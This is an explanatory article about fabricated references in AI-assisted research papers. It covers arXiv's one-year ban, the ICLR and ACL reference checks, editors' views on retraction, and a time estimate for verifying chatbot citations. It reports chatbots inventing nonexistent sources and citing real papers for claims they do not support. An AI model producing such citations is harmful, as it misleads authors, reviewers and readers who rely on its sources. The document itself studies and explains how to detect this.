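Preprint servers don't use peer review, so they rely mainly on penalties. In May 2026, arXiv clarified that authors risk a one-year ban for submitting unchecked AI output. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, listed "incorrect references" among the errors for which every author is responsible, in an announcement quoted by FlowingData (2026). According to CERN Courier (2026), arXiv imposes the ban only with "incontrovertible evidence", such as citations to nonexistent papers or an instruction from the model left in the text. It finds suspect papers through a detection program and readers' complaints. Times Higher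 Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) reports that research integrity experts welcomed the ban but doubted that arXiv could police it at scale.

Two AI conferences have carried out large checks themselves. One of them, ICLR (2026), ran a program over its 19,525 submissions, which raised many false alarms, for example when authors had translated a foreign title into English. The area chairs, who oversee groups of papers, reviewed the flagged references, and the program chairs then checked them all again by hand, so at least three people looked at each paper with a flagged reference. The organisers rejected every paper with a confirmed fabrication and allowed appeals. For the 2027 conference, ICLR requires a statement on AI use with every submission.

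In a statement about its 2026 conference, the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) reports finding nonexistent references in more than 100 accepted papers during a final check after peer review. Experts confirmed each case, and the organisers rejected the papers, although some authors may already have made travel plans. ACL says that authors must "manually confirm the existence and relevance of every cited source before submission", so checking only a sample is not enough for either.

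Editors disagree about what to do with published papers that contain fabricated references. In a commentary on the *Lancet* letter, the former journal editors Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara argue for retracting any paper with a hallucinated reference. Topaz told Retraction Watch that a correction may be more proportionate when one or two fabricated references are incidental to the findings, and David Resnik of the US National Institutes of Health also thinks the answer depends on the reference's role. Topaz and Resnik's position makes sense for repairing the literature, because removing an incidental reference doesn't change the results. But Bauchner and Rivara have a point, because a fabricated reference shows that nobody opened that source, which is a good reason to check the rest of the paper more closely before relying on it.

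### Does checking cancel the time saved?

One could object that a chatbot stops being useful if somebody has to read everything it cites. ICLR, ACL and the two audits don't report how long their checks took, so the calculation here assumes two minutes to look up a reference and open its link, and ten minutes to find a passage and compare it with the claim.

| Checks on a 40-citation report | Time |
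|---|---|
| All 40 lookups | 1 hour 20 minutes |
| Lookups, and 24 sources read, as in the council audit | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Lookups, and all 40 sources read | 8 hours |

Long legal judgments and papers with important details in an appendix would take far longer than ten minutes each to check. Software can speed up the lookups, but a person still has to investigate its warnings. Reading the sources takes most of the time, and no tool yet does it reliably.

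Whether the chatbot saves time overall depends on what the work would have taken without it:

time saved = time without the chatbot − (prompting and editing + checking)

If a report would take 20 hours to write by hand, and prompting and editing take one hour and a full check takes eight, using a model still saves 11 hours. An expert who could write the same report in six hours from sources already at hand would lose three hours. The objection is therefore right for short texts on familiar subjects, which a person who knows the literature should probably just write without a model.

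The objection is weaker where finding the sources is the slow part. The librarians' comparison of Perplexity with PubMed suggests that the chatbot saves search time, though nobody timed it. A careful author would read the sources with or without AI, so that reading is not extra work, though people who raise the objection tend to count it that way. The chatbot still saves such an author time on searching and drafting. An author who saves time only by not reading the sources has skipped part of the job.

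Rather than skip checks, a user can reduce the work by asking for ten well-chosen sources instead of 40, or by deleting background claims that nobody needs. Each deleted pair saves 12 minutes under these assumptions. A user can also start with an academic search tool. In a test of 100 references, Tay found that tools such as Consensus, Undermind and Elicit almost never invent works, because they retrieve real papers and use ordinary code to verify the citations. Lookups then turn up mostly small metadata errors, so the checker can spend the time reading the papers instead. That reading is still necessary because these tools also cite real papers for claims the papers don't support.
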